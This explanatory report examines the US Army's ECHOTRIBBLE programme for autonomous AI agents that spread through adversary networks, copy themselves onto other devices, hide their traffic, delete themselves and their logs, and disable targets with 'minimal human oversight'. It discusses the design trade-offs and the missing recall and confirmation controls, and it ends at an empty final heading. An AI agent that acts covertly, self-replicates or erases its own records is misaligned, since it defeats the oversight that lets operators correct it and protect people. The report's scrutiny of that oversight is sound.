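# What the US Army's ECHOTRIBBLE documents asked industry to build

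## The documents, who issued them, and the terms they use

ECHOTRIBBLE is a US Army project for AI agents that move through an adversary's computer networks and disable targets there. An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose and carry out a series of actions toward a goal. Army Cyber Command (ARCYBER), which defends Army networks and hacks military targets, sponsors the project. The command's technology center presented the idea to companies in Augusta, Georgia, on 24 June 2026. On 8 October, the center and an Augusta nonprofit chose one company's proposal. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026), published by the US news site The Intercept on 19 October, brought the project to a wide public, drawing on documents written for potential contractors.

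Part of that material was already public. In *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE*, published a day later on the technology site The Next Web, Stanciuc (2026) found two event pages, a summary and a set of slides on the nonprofit's website. Stanciuc also stated that The Next Web had not seen the documents The Intercept obtained. Readers can therefore check some of the reported details against an original, but for others they have only The Intercept's reading.

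### The command, its technology center and the nonprofit

ARCYBER has led the Army's cyber operations since 2010. It is the Army's part of US Cyber Command, the joint headquarters for American military operations in computer networks. Louisiana State University, which signed a research agreement with ARCYBER in January, says the command has more than 16,000 soldiers, civilians and contractors, with headquarters at Fort Gordon, Georgia (LSU 2026). Its tasks include "delivering cyberspace effects against adversaries", a military phrase that covers hacking. US Cyber Command also says ARCYBER has both offensive and defensive capabilities. An offensive project is therefore ordinary for this command, but who does the work is new. Biddle writes that until now it has mostly been soldiers at computers, such as those of the 780th Military Intelligence Brigade.

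The command had already discussed AI publicly in milder terms. When Army Secretary Dan Driscoll visited Fort Gordon in March 2026, ARCYBER demonstrated offensive and defensive capabilities, and its representative, Mollenkopf, said it was leading the Army's effort to apply AI to cyberspace operations. According to the remarks quoted in the U.S. Army's *Secretary of the Army sees future of cyber warfare, AI integration* (2026), the aim was to automate routine tasks and analyze large amounts of data so that soldiers could decide faster. ECHOTRIBBLE goes further because the software itself would find the target and act on it.

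*Documents Reveal Military Plan for Agentic AI That Hacks U.S. Adversaries* (Pearl, 2026), a Gizmodo report, says that "Army Central Command" was seeking help from the private sector, but the correct name is Army Cyber Command. US Army Central is the Army's headquarters for operations in the Middle East and nearby regions, and it has no known part in ECHOTRIBBLE. The error appears to be a slip, since the same sentence also mentions "Cybercommand". The same correction applies to later retellings that repeat the wrong name.

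ARCYBER's Cyber Technology and Innovation Center (ArCTIC) runs the project. LSU describes ArCTIC as a laboratory for research and capability development that operates ARCYBER's innovation hub at Fort Gordon. ArCTIC went to outside companies for ECHOTRIBBLE, though it also writes its own software. Wills (2026) reports in the Army news story *ArCTIC platform reduces program authorization time from months to hours* that an ArCTIC team automated the security review that new Army applications must pass, which cut approval from seven months to an average of two hours.

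The Cyber Fusion Innovation Center (CFIC) is the nonprofit hub in Augusta that brings those companies in. It hosted the ECHOTRIBBLE events and has the public documents on its website. The Georgia Cyber Innovation & Training Center's *Cyber Fusion Innovation Center* dates CFIC's founding to December 2020 and describes it as a DEFENSEWERX hub that works with ARCYBER under an other transaction agreement. DEFENSEWERX is a nonprofit from Niceville, Florida, that connects government bodies with small businesses and universities. According to ExecutiveGov's *DHS enlists DefenseWerx for homeland security innovation campaign*, it also does this for the Air Force Research Laboratory and the Naval Postgraduate School.

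An other transaction agreement is a form of US government contract, often used for prototypes, that falls outside most ordinary procurement rules. The agreement between CFIC and ARCYBER sets up the hub and its services. The contract for building ECHOTRIBBLE is separate, and CFIC says it will follow the October selection.

A sister project shows how the three bodies divide the work. Intelligence Community News' *ARCYBER to host AI Effects at the Edge assessment event* (2026) reproduces an April notice for an AI tool that would help write software payloads for Army missions. ARCYBER had identified the need, and CFIC worked with ArCTIC to find companies, using ArCTIC's method for finding and assessing proposals. ARCYBER's experts were to judge the entries, mainly on technical merit. The command wanted "non-FAR-based agreements", meaning contracts outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the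 main rules for US government purchasing. ECHOTRIBBLE went through a similar assessment event, so a contract of the same type is likely, but the April notice covers only the other project and doesn't confirm this.

The public pages on CFIC's site are close to first-hand evidence of what ARCYBER wanted, although CFIC is not part of the Army and its pages are not ARCYBER announcements. CFIC organized the events jointly with the command's own laboratory, and it had a practical reason to describe the project correctly, since companies were deciding from those pages whether to compete. The pages are weaker evidence about anything that happened after the selection, when the work passes to a company that CFIC has not named.

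### What the terms mean

The official name of the project is the "Agentic C2 Framework Tool", and each part of it needs explaining.

"Agentic" refers to AI agents. Most current agents use a large language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text that can also write code and operate other programs. A user gives the agent a goal, and the model picks a first step. The surrounding software carries out that step, and the model uses the result to pick the next one. Biddle's everyday examples are agents that schedule meetings or book tickets. Biddle also names Anthropic's Claude as an example of the kind of model that agents use, not as a component of ECHOTRIBBLE.

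"C2" stands for command and control, which has two meanings that are easy to confuse in an Army document. In most Army writing it means commanding forces, which involves knowing where units are, deciding what they should do and sending them orders. The U.S. Army's *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control* uses it that way to describe a workshop on how commercial AI could help commanders. In computer security, a C2 framework is software that operators use to send instructions to programs placed on other computers, which carry them out and return the results. Such frameworks are widely used, both legally by penetration testers, whom organizations hire to look for weaknesses in their own systems, and by criminals. The security company Silent Push found criminals delivering malicious software with AdaptixC2, a free framework popular among testers.

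The computer-security meaning fits ECHOTRIBBLE, because the published descriptions deal with software that travels through networks and acts on what it finds there, not with directing troops. In an ordinary C2 framework, which is a type of hacking tool, a person decides what each planted program does next. "Agentic" suggests that the programs would make at least some of those decisions themselves. "Framework" suggests a reusable base from which the Army could prepare many missions, which agrees with Biddle's description of ECHOTRIBBLE as a platform. The name alone does not show how much the software would decide.

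A worm is a program that can copy itself from one computer to another without anyone's help, whereas an ordinary virus needs a person to open an infected file. Biddle wrote that the planned software would work "almost like" a worm. The word does not appear in any of the Army wording that the press has quoted, but the reporter's comparison is fair because the Army's own slides include an example in which the software copies itself to other devices.

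An air-gapped system is a computer or network with no connection to outside networks. Militaries and operators of critical equipment isolate their most sensitive machines this way. An attacker's software inside such a system cannot receive instructions from a distant operator, so it must either follow instructions it already carries or choose its own actions. An ordinary C2 framework depends on two-way communication and is of little use there, which may be one reason ARCYBER wanted agents.

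### The documents one by one

Press reports have drawn on five documents. Four are on CFIC's website, and The Intercept obtained the fifth.

On its public page for the June event, CFIC wrote that the tool "must operate with minimal human oversight" and must work in "contested, air-gapped, or cloud-native systems", as Stanciuc quotes it. "Contested" means that an opponent is actively resisting, and "cloud-native" systems are built to run in remote data centers. Pearl links to the same page for a shorter description of a tool for navigating infrastructure and for identifying and neutralizing threats. The phrase about human oversight is probably the most striking in the record. Some retellings present it as a discovery from private files, including Bot Mutiny's *Army Cyber Command Plans ECHOTRIBBLE Autonomous AI Agents to "Neutralize" Targets* (2026), a summary of The Intercept's report. The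 phrase is among the best-established details because it appeared on an open web page addressed to industry.

The event summary, written after the June meeting, is a public PDF. It lists the 43 people who attended, from 29 organizations. It also contains the sentence that most coverage quotes, about a tool that moves through infrastructure on its own while "identifying and neutralizing identified threats/targets". Biddle quotes the same words from an ARCYBER document circulated to potential contractors, so either Biddle was reading this summary or the command used the sentence twice.

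The slides from the June event are also public. Stanciuc describes a worked example from them in which the software starts on one laptop, looks for other devices on the same network, and replicates itself for three of them: a Windows 11 PC, an Apple desktop and an iPad. The Army's own presentation therefore supports the claim that ECHOTRIBBLE would replicate itself, independently of the comparison with a worm. The slides also give a planned delivery date for a prototype, which is evidence only of what the Army intended in June.

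The official name and almost everything known about the competition come from CFIC's page for the October assessment event, the fourth public document: the 65 white papers (short written proposals, submitted before any contract), the five presentations and the choice of one company. Two articles disagree about how far the competition had progressed. Gizmodo wrote in a subheading on 19 October that the project was "still in the whitepaper phase". The next day Stanciuc, citing CFIC's website, reported that ArCTIC and CFIC had made their choice on 8 October. Stanciuc's account is more specific and describes a later stage, so it should take precedence.

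The Intercept obtained the question-and-answer document for potential contractors, the only one of the documents that no outlet has reported finding on a public site. According to Biddle, it describes ECHOTRIBBLE as "primarily focused" on offensive missions and explains that "neutralizing" could include "disabling the threat completely or temporarily, deleting the threat from the target."

The public wording alone could describe a defensive tool. Security teams also talk of identifying and neutralizing threats, by which they mean intruders on their own networks. The doubled term "threats/targets" suggests attack but doesn't exclude defense. The fifth document, the question-and-answer document, is important because it says that ECHOTRIBBLE is primarily for offense. The public has that statement only through The Intercept. There is little reason to doubt the quotation, which fits ARCYBER's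 mission and appeared in quotation marks under a named reporter. But "primarily" allows for defensive uses, and outsiders cannot read the surrounding answers to see what those might be.

Some reported details are not clearly tied to any one of the five documents. Bot Mutiny, citing The Intercept, reports that operators could set "predefined triggers", conditions fixed before launch that determine what the software attacks and where, and that the software must be capable of "Self-Directed Behavior". It attributes both phrases only to "the documents", which it had not read. The same is true of the reports that the agents would communicate little with the Army, hide the messages they did send and remove themselves when finished. Tom's Hardware's *US Army reportedly developing program that would deploy AI agents* repeats several of these points, but it also restates The Intercept's reporting,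 so it is not independent confirmation. The quoted phrases are presumably the Army's own, but the rest is paraphrase, which can make a requirement sound firmer or broader than the original.

Tom's Hardware also describes The Intercept's sources as leaked official documents, but that label fits only some of them. Biddle himself uses the words "obtained" and "reviewed". Anyone who visited CFIC's site could open the event pages, the summary and the slides, and even the question-and-answer document was written for outside companies. Pearl similarly observed in Gizmodo that ECHOTRIBBLE was hardly a top-secret program. ARCYBER did not answer The Intercept's questions, so the command has made no statement confirming, correcting or disputing any of the five documents.

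## What the software was required to do

The published requirements for ECHOTRIBBLE list what the software must be able to do. The parts that reporters have quoted or paraphrased include no maximum size, time limit or success rate, and do not list the equipment that the software must be able to attack. Such details usually belong in a statement of work, the part of a contract that sets out what the supplier must deliver. Stanciuc reports that the statement of work for ECHOTRIBBLE was still to come after the October selection.

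The fullest list of the public requirements comes from Antipov (2026), in *Пентагон хочет использовать агентов с искусственным интеллектом против врагов* ("The Pentagon wants to use AI agents against enemies"), an article on the Russian security news site SecurityLab. According to Antipov, CFIC asks on its October page for a modular agent that explores digital infrastructure by itself, notices changes around it, finds anomalies and neutralizes specified threats or targets. The agent should also work covertly, use few resources and need little operator control. Because this is a Russian paraphrase of an English page, individual words in it are weak evidence of the original wording. It is still useful evidence on stealth and small size, because Antipov attributes both to a public page, while Tom's Hardware repeats them from The Intercept's report.

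An ordinary worm follows a script fixed in advance. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence and Cyberattacks* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for the US Congress, includes an IBM definition that lists adaptability as a feature of agentic AI. The requirement to notice changes and anomalies makes most sense for software that can adapt its plan when a network differs from what its makers expected.

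### Arriving on a first device

The worked example in the June slides starts with the software already in place. Bot Mutiny describes it as "uploaded to a laptop", and Stanciuc writes that it "lands on a laptop". Both verbs are the reporters' own, and neither shows how the software gets there. A soldier who already has access to the network could put it there, or a different hacking tool could.

The reported text therefore does not describe how ARCYBER would first enter a network, and ECHOTRIBBLE may not be meant to do that. Operators normally use a C2 framework after they have gained access to at least one computer, so leaving the first entry to other tools would fit the project's official name. Even if another tool provided the first entry, the software would still have to break into devices, for example to get from the laptop onto someone else's iPad.

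The laptop itself may be a target. Bot Mutiny quotes the presentation as stating that the software then "identifies other potential targets". The word "other" suggests that the first device already counts as one, though a single word on a slide is weak evidence.

### Finding other devices

In the example, the software searches the laptop's own network for devices and finds three. The slides do not define "potential target", which could mean every device the software can reach or only those that match a description the Army supplied. All three devices receive a copy, but the reported wording does not show that any of them is the mission's objective. The slides seem to use "target" both for a device the software passes through and for one it is supposed to disable. A contract would have to separate the two, because the Army might accept a copy on a device it would never want disabled.

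The event summary describes moving through "infrastructures", which could include many connected networks, but the example covers only one network with four devices.

The term "anomalies" in Antipov's list is also open to interpretation. On an adversary's network, an anomaly might be a sign that defenders have noticed the software, or an unusual machine that could be the one the Army wants. On the Army's own network, it would more likely mean traces of an intruder. These are different detection problems, and software that is good at one may not be good at the others.

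### Copying itself

After finding the three devices, the software "produces a replica of itself tailored specifically for" an iPad, an Apple desktop and a Windows 11 PC, according to the presentation as quoted in Bot Mutiny. This is hard because the three run different operating systems, and a program built for one does not ordinarily run on the others. An exact copy of the laptop's version would work on one of the three at most. The iPad is probably the most difficult, since Apple restricts what software can run on it and keeps each app separate from the rest.

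The slide mentions "a replica" but lists three devices. Stanciuc and Antipov both take this to mean several versions, the only reading that works technically. The example would end with four instances of the software, the original and three adapted copies.

The word "produces" leaves open where the adapted versions come from. The supplier could build a version for each common operating system beforehand, and the software would pick the right one, which takes little AI. Alternatively, the AI model could write or change the code during the mission, once it has seen what the device is. This would be much more ambitious, and could in principle handle equipment that nobody had prepared for. It would also be harder to check, because the Army can test prebuilt versions before launch but not code written once the software is inside an adversary's network.

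Antipov and Tom's Hardware both describe the agents as modular, which fits the simpler method somewhat better. Users can add, remove or exchange the parts of modular software, so the Army could assemble only what a mission needs. But one of those parts could also write new code, so modular agents could use either method.

The example stops after one round of copying. The reported text does not specify whether the copy on the Windows PC would then look for more devices, how many copies a mission may make, or whether the copies would work together or each pursue the target alone. Bot Mutiny calls the example hypothetical, and it is best read as a description of what ARCYBER wanted, not as evidence that anyone had made software that could do it.

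### Reaching the target

The Intercept's comparison with a worm applies to this part of the mission. Pearl quotes Biddle, who describes software "hopping from device to device until it finds the Army's quarry" in his own words, not the Army's. It is unknown how long the software would keep searching, or what would make it stop before finding its target.

It is also unclear who picks the target. The event summary refers to "identifying and neutralizing identified threats/targets", which can be read in two ways. Either the Army has already named the targets and the software only has to locate them, or the software also chooses them. Antipov's paraphrase, which refers to "specified" threats or targets, fits the first reading, as does the report that operators could set predefined triggers before launch.

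CFIC's June page lists three settings, "contested, air-gapped, or cloud-native systems", and each poses a different problem. Tom's Hardware combines two of them into "contested cloud environments", which makes the requirement sound narrower than it is.

In a contested system, defenders may disconnect a machine or change a password while the software is at work. A plan that was right an hour earlier can then fail, so the ability to notice changes would be useful.

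The air-gapped setting has caused the most confusion. The sentence that Pearl reproduces also describes the software "hitting targets" on systems "disconnected from networks entirely", which could suggest that ECHOTRIBBLE must cross the gap by itself. Antipov rejects that reading and says the open documents require only that the agent can work inside such an environment after someone has delivered it there. This is closer to CFIC's wording, which describes where the tool must operate. How it would get there is unexplained, as is how it would first enter an ordinary network.

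The idea of software hopping between devices fits cloud-native systems poorly. These systems consist largely of virtual machines, programs that behave like separate computers, which the owner's software may create and delete within minutes. A copy of ECHOTRIBBLE could be deleted along with its virtual machine even if nobody had noticed it. The target might also be a service spread over many machines, and disabling one would then achieve little.

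The "or" in CFIC's phrase leaves some doubt about whether one version of the tool must handle all three settings. A modular product could meet the requirement with a different set of parts for each setting, which would be considerably easier to build than a single agent that adapts to whichever setting it is in.

### Neutralizing the target

The question-and-answer document explains "neutralizing" only by examples: disabling the threat "completely or temporarily" and "deleting the threat from the target". Biddle writes that neutralizing "could include" these effects, so the list may not be complete. The list does not mention physical damage, stealing information or secretly changing data. Because this was a short answer to vendors, these omissions are weak evidence that the Army had ruled them out.

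The phrase about deletion is odd because it treats the threat as something located on the target. Read literally, it describes removing something from a device, such as a hostile program or a set of files, while the device keeps running. That is a smaller effect than wiping or wrecking the device. The first phrase, "disabling the threat completely," is broader and could apply to a program, a single computer or a whole control system. But the Army's documents join "threats" and "targets" with a slash, so the wording is weak evidence that the Army meant to distinguish them.

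These effects also place different demands on the software. To delete a program, it must recognize that program and remove every part that could restore it. A complete shutdown must survive the owner's attempts at repair, though the reported wording does not say for how long. An owner with good backups may recover in a day from damage that looked permanent. A temporary effect must end, which is hard to reconcile with the report that the software removes itself when its task is complete. If nothing of ECHOTRIBBLE remains on the device, the effect must expire on its own or the owner must undo it. Alternatively, the software could stay until it has restored the device, giving defenders more time to find it.

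The same document's phrase "primarily focused" on offense leaves room for secondary uses. The most likely is defending the Army's own networks, where "deleting the threat from the target" would naturally describe removing an intruder's software from an Army computer. Defensive use might even explain that wording.

The list of requirements suggests an offensive tool even without that document. The Army has lawful access to every device on its own network and can keep a connection open to the software it runs there, so it has little need there for a tool that hides its messages and erases itself afterwards. Stealth has some defensive value, since an intruder who notices a search may change tactics or leave. But a buyer who mainly wanted a defensive tool would have had less reason to ask for this combination.

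### Reporting back and removing itself

The press paraphrases describe the agents as reporting back only "minimally" but do not define the word. It might mean one message at the end of a mission or a short message at each stage. It is also unclear whether the software would ever wait for a reply, which affects how much control an operator keeps once a mission has begun.

Limited reporting would also make it harder for ARCYBER to know the result. If the software sends nothing from inside an air-gapped system, ARCYBER would have to learn by other means whether it had found the target, since the lack of a signal could mean that it had succeeded, that it had failed or that a copy was still searching.

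Bot Mutiny says the agents would "effectively self-destruct" once their task was complete, ideally without the target noticing. "Self-destruct" is another term from the press coverage. For software, it means deleting its own files and stopping its running programs, and does not imply damage to the device. "Ideally" suggests that going unnoticed was preferred but not required, although that word may also be a reporter's.

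The slides' example shows why ending a mission could be difficult. If the Army wanted to disable the Apple desktop, the copy there would do so and delete itself. The copies on the laptop, the iPad and the Windows PC would keep running unless they received a signal that the task was complete. The copies could send one another that signal, but defenders might see the extra traffic. A fixed expiry time would need no messages, but it might end a mission too early. It would also stop the copies if the target was not on the network and the task was never completed. The reported text mentions neither method.

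### What an acceptance test would have to show

A buyer uses an acceptance test to decide whether a delivered product meets the contract. No press report describes one for ECHOTRIBBLE. The table lists what such a test would need to show for the reported requirements, using a closed network that the testers had built for it.

| Step | What the test would have to show |
|---|---|
| First device | The software runs on each agreed type of device within set limits on memory and processing power. It stays inactive until the starting conditions hold. |
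| Finding devices | Its list of devices matches the testers' own, even after they add or remove a device during the run. |
| Copying | Each version works on the system it is meant for, and no copy appears on a device outside the permitted set. |
| Reaching the target | The software picks the right target from among similar devices. It does so against active defenders, with all outside links cut, and in a cloud system. |
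| Neutralizing | The target shows the effect that the Army ordered and no other. After a temporary effect, it works again on time with its data intact. |
| Reporting | Traffic stays within the agreed limit, and the reports match what the testers saw for themselves. |
| Removal | No copy remains anywhere, including on a device that was off when the mission ended. The same holds after a run with no target to find. |

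Testers would have to repeat every trial, because an agent built on a language model can take different steps each time, even on an identical network. If the software completes *n* independent runs without a failure, a standard statistical rule gives 95 percent confidence that its true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Thirty clean runs would therefore put the upper limit at about one failure in ten missions, and about 300 would lower it to one in a hundred. These figures hold only for networks like the one in the test.

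Modularity adds to the work, because ten optional parts allow 1,024 combinations. No one would test them all, so the Army would have to decide which ones it was prepared to use.

### Where the AI model would run

The published descriptions leave open the main design question, which is where the agent's AI model would run. An agent needs its model, or some substitute, each time it chooses a step. The model could travel with the software and run on the devices the software reaches, or it could stay on a distant server, with the software sending a description of what it has found and receiving the next instruction.

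Some of ARCYBER's requirements favor software that carries its model with it, while another favors keeping the model on a server. Work inside an air-gapped system favors carrying the model, since software there cannot contact a server. The reported wish for few transmissions also favors carrying it, because a 200-step mission would take 200 exchanges with a server if each step took one. The requirement to use few resources favors the server, because the program on each device could then be very small.

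A rough calculation shows the scale of the conflict. A model's size is roughly the number of its parameters, the numerical values set in training, multiplied by the space each one takes up. A model with 8 billion parameters is small by current standards, but at 4 bits per parameter it takes up about 4 gigabytes. Four bits is already a compressed format that makes the model somewhat less accurate. At 16 bits, another common format, the same model takes up 16 gigabytes. Stuxnet, the worm that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant, was about half a megabyte, so the compressed model alone would be some 8,000 times as large.

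In the slides' example, the software would have to send that model to three devices, 12 gigabytes in all. Over a 100-megabit-per-second connection, each transfer would take a little over five minutes. The model would fill half the memory of a laptop with 8 gigabytes. It would also run slowly, because small models usually read almost all their parameters for every token, or short piece of text, that they generate. If the laptop's memory can deliver 50 gigabytes per second, the limit is about 12 tokens per second. An agent with hours to spare could work at that speed, but the laptop's owner might well notice the load.

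A larger model would usually make better decisions but would be far harder to move. At 4 bits per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes up 500 gigabytes, more than many laptops can store. A server can run a model of that size and serve many copies of the software at once. Keeping the model on a server also protects it, because if it traveled with the software, an adversary could obtain the model whenever a copy failed to delete itself.

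The two designs can be combined. The software could carry a small model, or a set of fixed rules, and consult a larger model whenever it had a connection. Alternatively, the model could plan the mission and prepare the adapted versions on the Army's own computers before launch, so that the software carried only the finished plan. That would solve the problem of size, but it would work poorly in an unfamiliar network, and it fits poorly with the "Self-Directed Behavior" that Bot Mutiny quotes from the documents.

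If the Army wants one tool for all three of CFIC's settings, a design that relies entirely on a server would fail in the air-gapped one. The tool would have to carry at least part of the decision-making with it, though fixed rules might do some of that without a language model. A size limit in the eventual contract would therefore be good evidence of what ARCYBER is buying. A limit of several gigabytes would leave room for a small language model, but ten megabytes would hold only 20 million parameters at 4 bits each, far too few for a language model that could plan a mission.

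## How much human control the documents allow

Under the ECHOTRIBBLE documents, the tool "must operate with minimal human oversight" and be capable of "Self-Directed Behavior". The Army could also give it "predefined triggers" before launch. These phrases describe a product to companies that might build it. Separate orders would normally limit who may launch it and under what conditions, so the phrases are better evidence of what the software must manage without people than of how much freedom a commander would give it.

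### What the three phrases mean

Like Stanciuc, Markovic (2026), in *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks*, quotes the wording on oversight from CFIC's public page. The word "must" makes it a firm requirement, but CFIC does not define "minimal". It could mean the least oversight that Army rules permit, or so little that one operator could run many missions at once. If ARCYBER had wanted no oversight, CFIC could have written "without human oversight". The wording allows for a person who can stop a mission but does not require one.

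Bot Mutiny's summary of The Intercept's report says the Army "will be able to" set the triggers, and Markovic's says operators "can" do so, so both describe setting them as an option. A trigger, such as finding a machine with a certain name, starts an action but does not by itself forbid the software from acting elsewhere. For that, the Army would also need a rule that the software may attack only what the triggers specify, or a list of things it must never touch, and the reported text contains neither. Both summaries also call the triggers "initial", which might mean that the software could later add its own, though the word probably comes from Biddle's article rather than the Army.

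"Self-Directed Behavior" is the vaguest of the phrases. The capital letters suggest a heading or an item in a feature list, but no outlet has quoted any text that explains the phrase. The software might choose only its route through a network, or it might also choose when to attack, or even which target to attack.

The triggers favor a narrow reading, in which people choose the target and the software only works out how to reach it, because triggers that fix "what and where" would have little purpose if the software could ignore them. ECHOTRIBBLE would then be somewhat like a homing missile, which steers itself to a target that a person has chosen. But a missile usually flies for minutes, whereas software could spend weeks in a network. In that time the owner could give the target machine a different job, which could make the original decision to attack it a bad one.

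### Decisions before, during and after a mission

Military officials often describe human control by a person's place in "the loop". A person in the loop approves each important action before the machine takes it. A person on the loop watches and can step in, and a person out of the loop neither watches nor steps in. These terms cover only the time the machine is operating, but people also make decisions before and after a mission.

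| Stage | Decision | What the reported text covers |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | Whether to launch, and on whose authority | Nothing |
| Before launch | What to attack, and where | Operators can set triggers |
| Before launch | What the software must leave alone, and when it must give up | Nothing |
| Before launch | Whether the effect is temporary or permanent | Both are possible, but the text does not show who chooses |
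| During the mission | Whether to enter the next device | Minimal oversight and self-directed behavior, with no approval step |
| During the mission | Whether to go ahead once the software has found the target | The same |
| During the mission | Whether to call the mission off | Nothing |
| After the mission | Whether the attack worked | The software reports back as little as possible |
| After the mission | Why the software acted as it did, and who answers for a mistake | Nothing |

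The reported text clearly gives people a role in only one of these decisions, choosing what and where to attack. It either omits the others or suggests leaving them to the software. The omissions are weak evidence that ARCYBER wants no human control there, because a short description for vendors would probably leave out launch authority anyway.

Two omissions matter more because they affect how a supplier would build the software. One is a final confirmation, in which the software reports that it has found the target and waits for permission to disable it. This would require only one exchange of messages per mission, so even software that seldom communicates could do it, as long as a link exists. The other is a recall command. The software would have to check for it from time to time, and each check would give defenders a chance to detect the software. Adding either feature now, during design,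 would be much easier than adding it to a finished product.

Human control after a mission depends on records. If an agent disables the wrong machine, investigators need to know what it found there and why it went ahead. Software that removes itself would normally remove its log too, unless it transmitted the log first. A full log is a far larger message than a one-line report. ARCYBER could ask for a short summary of each decision instead, but that would show only what the software recorded about itself.

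### The Army's case for autonomy

The published descriptions do not explain why ARCYBER wants so little oversight. Army officials have made a general case for autonomous agents elsewhere, and readers can infer the rest of the explanation from the settings on CFIC's page.

The best reason to let software act without human control is that operators may be unable to communicate with it. No operator can reach software inside an air-gapped system, so without an autonomous agent the Army would have to rely on a fixed script or give up the mission. An agent might be more careful than a script, because it could recognize that a machine was not the one its operators had described and leave it alone. Defenders could also cut a link halfway through a mission, and software that stopped to wait for orders might sit there until they found it.

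This argument applies to only some of the work, though, because cloud-native systems are usually connected, and so are many contested ones. ARCYBER could have asked for human approval whenever a link was available and independent action only when it was not. Instead, the quoted sentence applies minimal oversight to the whole tool, whether or not a link is available.

Speed is the reason officials give most often. Suppose a mission takes 200 steps and a person needs two minutes to approve each one. The approvals alone take 6 hours and 40 minutes, which is a long time if the defenders have AI agents that react in seconds. Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, who heads ARCYBER, claims even larger gains for slower work. He said an agent could complete in two days what took an analytics support officer six months (Ceder, 2026, *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*). That figure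 concerns analysis, and the article does not describe how the command measured it.

The Army tested the argument about speed in a tabletop exercise, in which participants talk through an imagined crisis. On 27 April 2026, it brought 14 senior executives to the Pentagon from companies including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and CrowdStrike. In the scenario, a future crisis in the Indo-Pacific, an adversary used AI to launch continuous, adapting attacks on Army networks faster than human defenders could respond. The executives had to name existing AI tools that could help. The U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026) gives no joint conclusion, but it reports that Eubank took away 19 points for improvement, none of them a specific product.

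Developments Today's *The Army is testing how far autonomous cyber defense should go* states the result more plainly: defense at human speed may no longer be enough against attackers whose AI changes tactics faster than people can respond. According to the same article, Brandon Pugh, the Army secretary's principal cyber adviser, would adjust oversight to circumstances. A person might supervise by default in peacetime, but the Army might let agents act more freely during a wave of attacks in wartime. Eubank went further, telling reporters, "It's not just about augmenting the human," and warning that the Army would otherwise fall behind (Axios, *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses*, 2026).

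The exercise gives ECHOTRIBBLE only limited support. Its scenario assumed that attacks would outpace human defenders, so its main conclusion largely repeats that assumption. Several of the participants also sell AI or security software. Most importantly, officials told Axios that the exercise concerned how AI could secure Army networks, not how the Army might use it to attack. Defenders must respond whenever an attack comes, but attackers can usually choose when to start and can take days to prepare. Attackers most need speed after defenders have noticed the intrusion. Before then, pausing for human approval is much less of a disadvantage.

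Staffing is also a simpler motive for reducing human supervision. Eubank told DefenseScoop in August that the command had to augment its workforce and that creating and training agents was the fastest and easiest way to do it. An offensive tool that needed constant supervision would do little to meet that need.

### What the command says in public

Eubank has described much closer supervision than the ECHOTRIBBLE wording suggests. DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to 'hunt'* reports that he told a conference in Augusta on 19 August 2026 that people answered for every risk and that the command had not "turned any agents loose" to accept risk for themselves. In AFCEA's account of the same speech, agents go on missions "with a human watching", and after a mistake they learn the right way and retrain.

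Eubank was presenting Task Force Lexington, a group of about eight to ten soldiers and civilians that ARCYBER set up in April. It builds agents for jobs that people do in the command, such as data engineer, host analyst and exploitation analyst. By August, the command had 17 "agentic mission elements" and cyber protection elements that searched the Defense Department's own network every day. It also had agents on a red team, which attacks its own side's systems to find weaknesses. Eubank said the command had avoided commercial frontier models, partly because of their cost.

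By October the task force had planned a Cyber Protection Team made up entirely of agents. The agents train in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, before people let them into the Army's network. So far none had strayed, Eubank said in DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026). He said the command bases its guardrails on what its people have learned about securing, defending and attacking networks, and then aims to "incrementally reduce the guardrails over time".

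Eubank said at the Association of the United States Army's conference in Washington in October that all of the command's work was "safeguarded human-in-the-loop" for now. Ceder reports that a governance board inside ARCYBER decides which tasks an agent may do unsupervised, and that every team of agents checked in with its human team daily. A daily check is much looser than approval of each action, because an agent can take thousands of steps in a day. Eubank's "in the loop" may therefore be closer to what others call "on the loop".

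These statements do not directly contradict the ECHOTRIBBLE documents. Eubank was describing agents in use, and ECHOTRIBBLE was then a set of proposals. Most of Task Force Lexington's known work also takes place on the Defense Department's own network, where the command can watch an agent continuously and shut it down. His statement about risk concerns responsibility and offers little assurance about supervision, so it could remain true even if ARCYBER used ECHOTRIBBLE exactly as the documents describe. A commander who approved the launch would hold the risk, in the military sense of answering for the outcome, without knowing each step the software took.

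Task Force Lexington, however, starts its agents with tight limits and loosens them as people see how the agents behave, while the ECHOTRIBBLE wording makes minimal oversight a feature of the product from the beginning. The two approaches could fit together if the tool also had a supervised mode, which the governance board would require until it trusted the software. Neither the reported text nor Eubank's remarks mention such a mode, and Eubank did not link the board to ECHOTRIBBLE in the published accounts.

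An earlier ARCYBER roadmap reportedly gave 2033 as the date for semi-autonomous agents, seven years after the command asked industry for this tool. That date had probably become outdated. Eubank said in April that agentic AI the command had expected in 12 to 18 months had "arrived today", and by August its agents were searching a live network with people watching. The roadmap is now poor evidence of ARCYBER's plans, though it shows how quickly they changed.

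A statement from US Cyber Command, the joint headquarters above ARCYBER, is the hardest to reconcile with ECHOTRIBBLE. Its chief AI officer, Brig. Gen. Reid Novotny, said the command "would never unleash a human-out-of-the-loop tool" and then find that it had turned something on by accident. Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) takes this to mean that fully autonomous use is ruled out, while the command tests different levels of oversight. "Minimal" oversight could still meet that standard, but ECHOTRIBBLE inside an air-gapped system could not, unless a decision made before launch counts as keeping a person in the loop. Novotny's full sentence can also be read as a promise to avoid carelessness more than autonomy.

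The Army describes its defensive agents more cautiously. Project Griffin is a separate effort to build agents that detect and respond to attacks on Army networks. Pugh said these agents would act with a human operator, or "perhaps in the future even autonomously". He acknowledged in AFCEA's *The Army Seeks Solutions To Respond Agentically to Cyber Threats* that this raised policy and legal questions. Harper (2026) reported in *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative* that the Army chose Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology for Griffin in October. Amazon also attended the June ECHOTRIBBLE event, so the two projects are easy to confuse. Agents on the Army's own networks would begin with a human operator. For an offensive tool on someone else's network, the Army asks in its public wording for as little oversight as possible, a difference that broken communications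 links only partly explain.

### Which rules would apply

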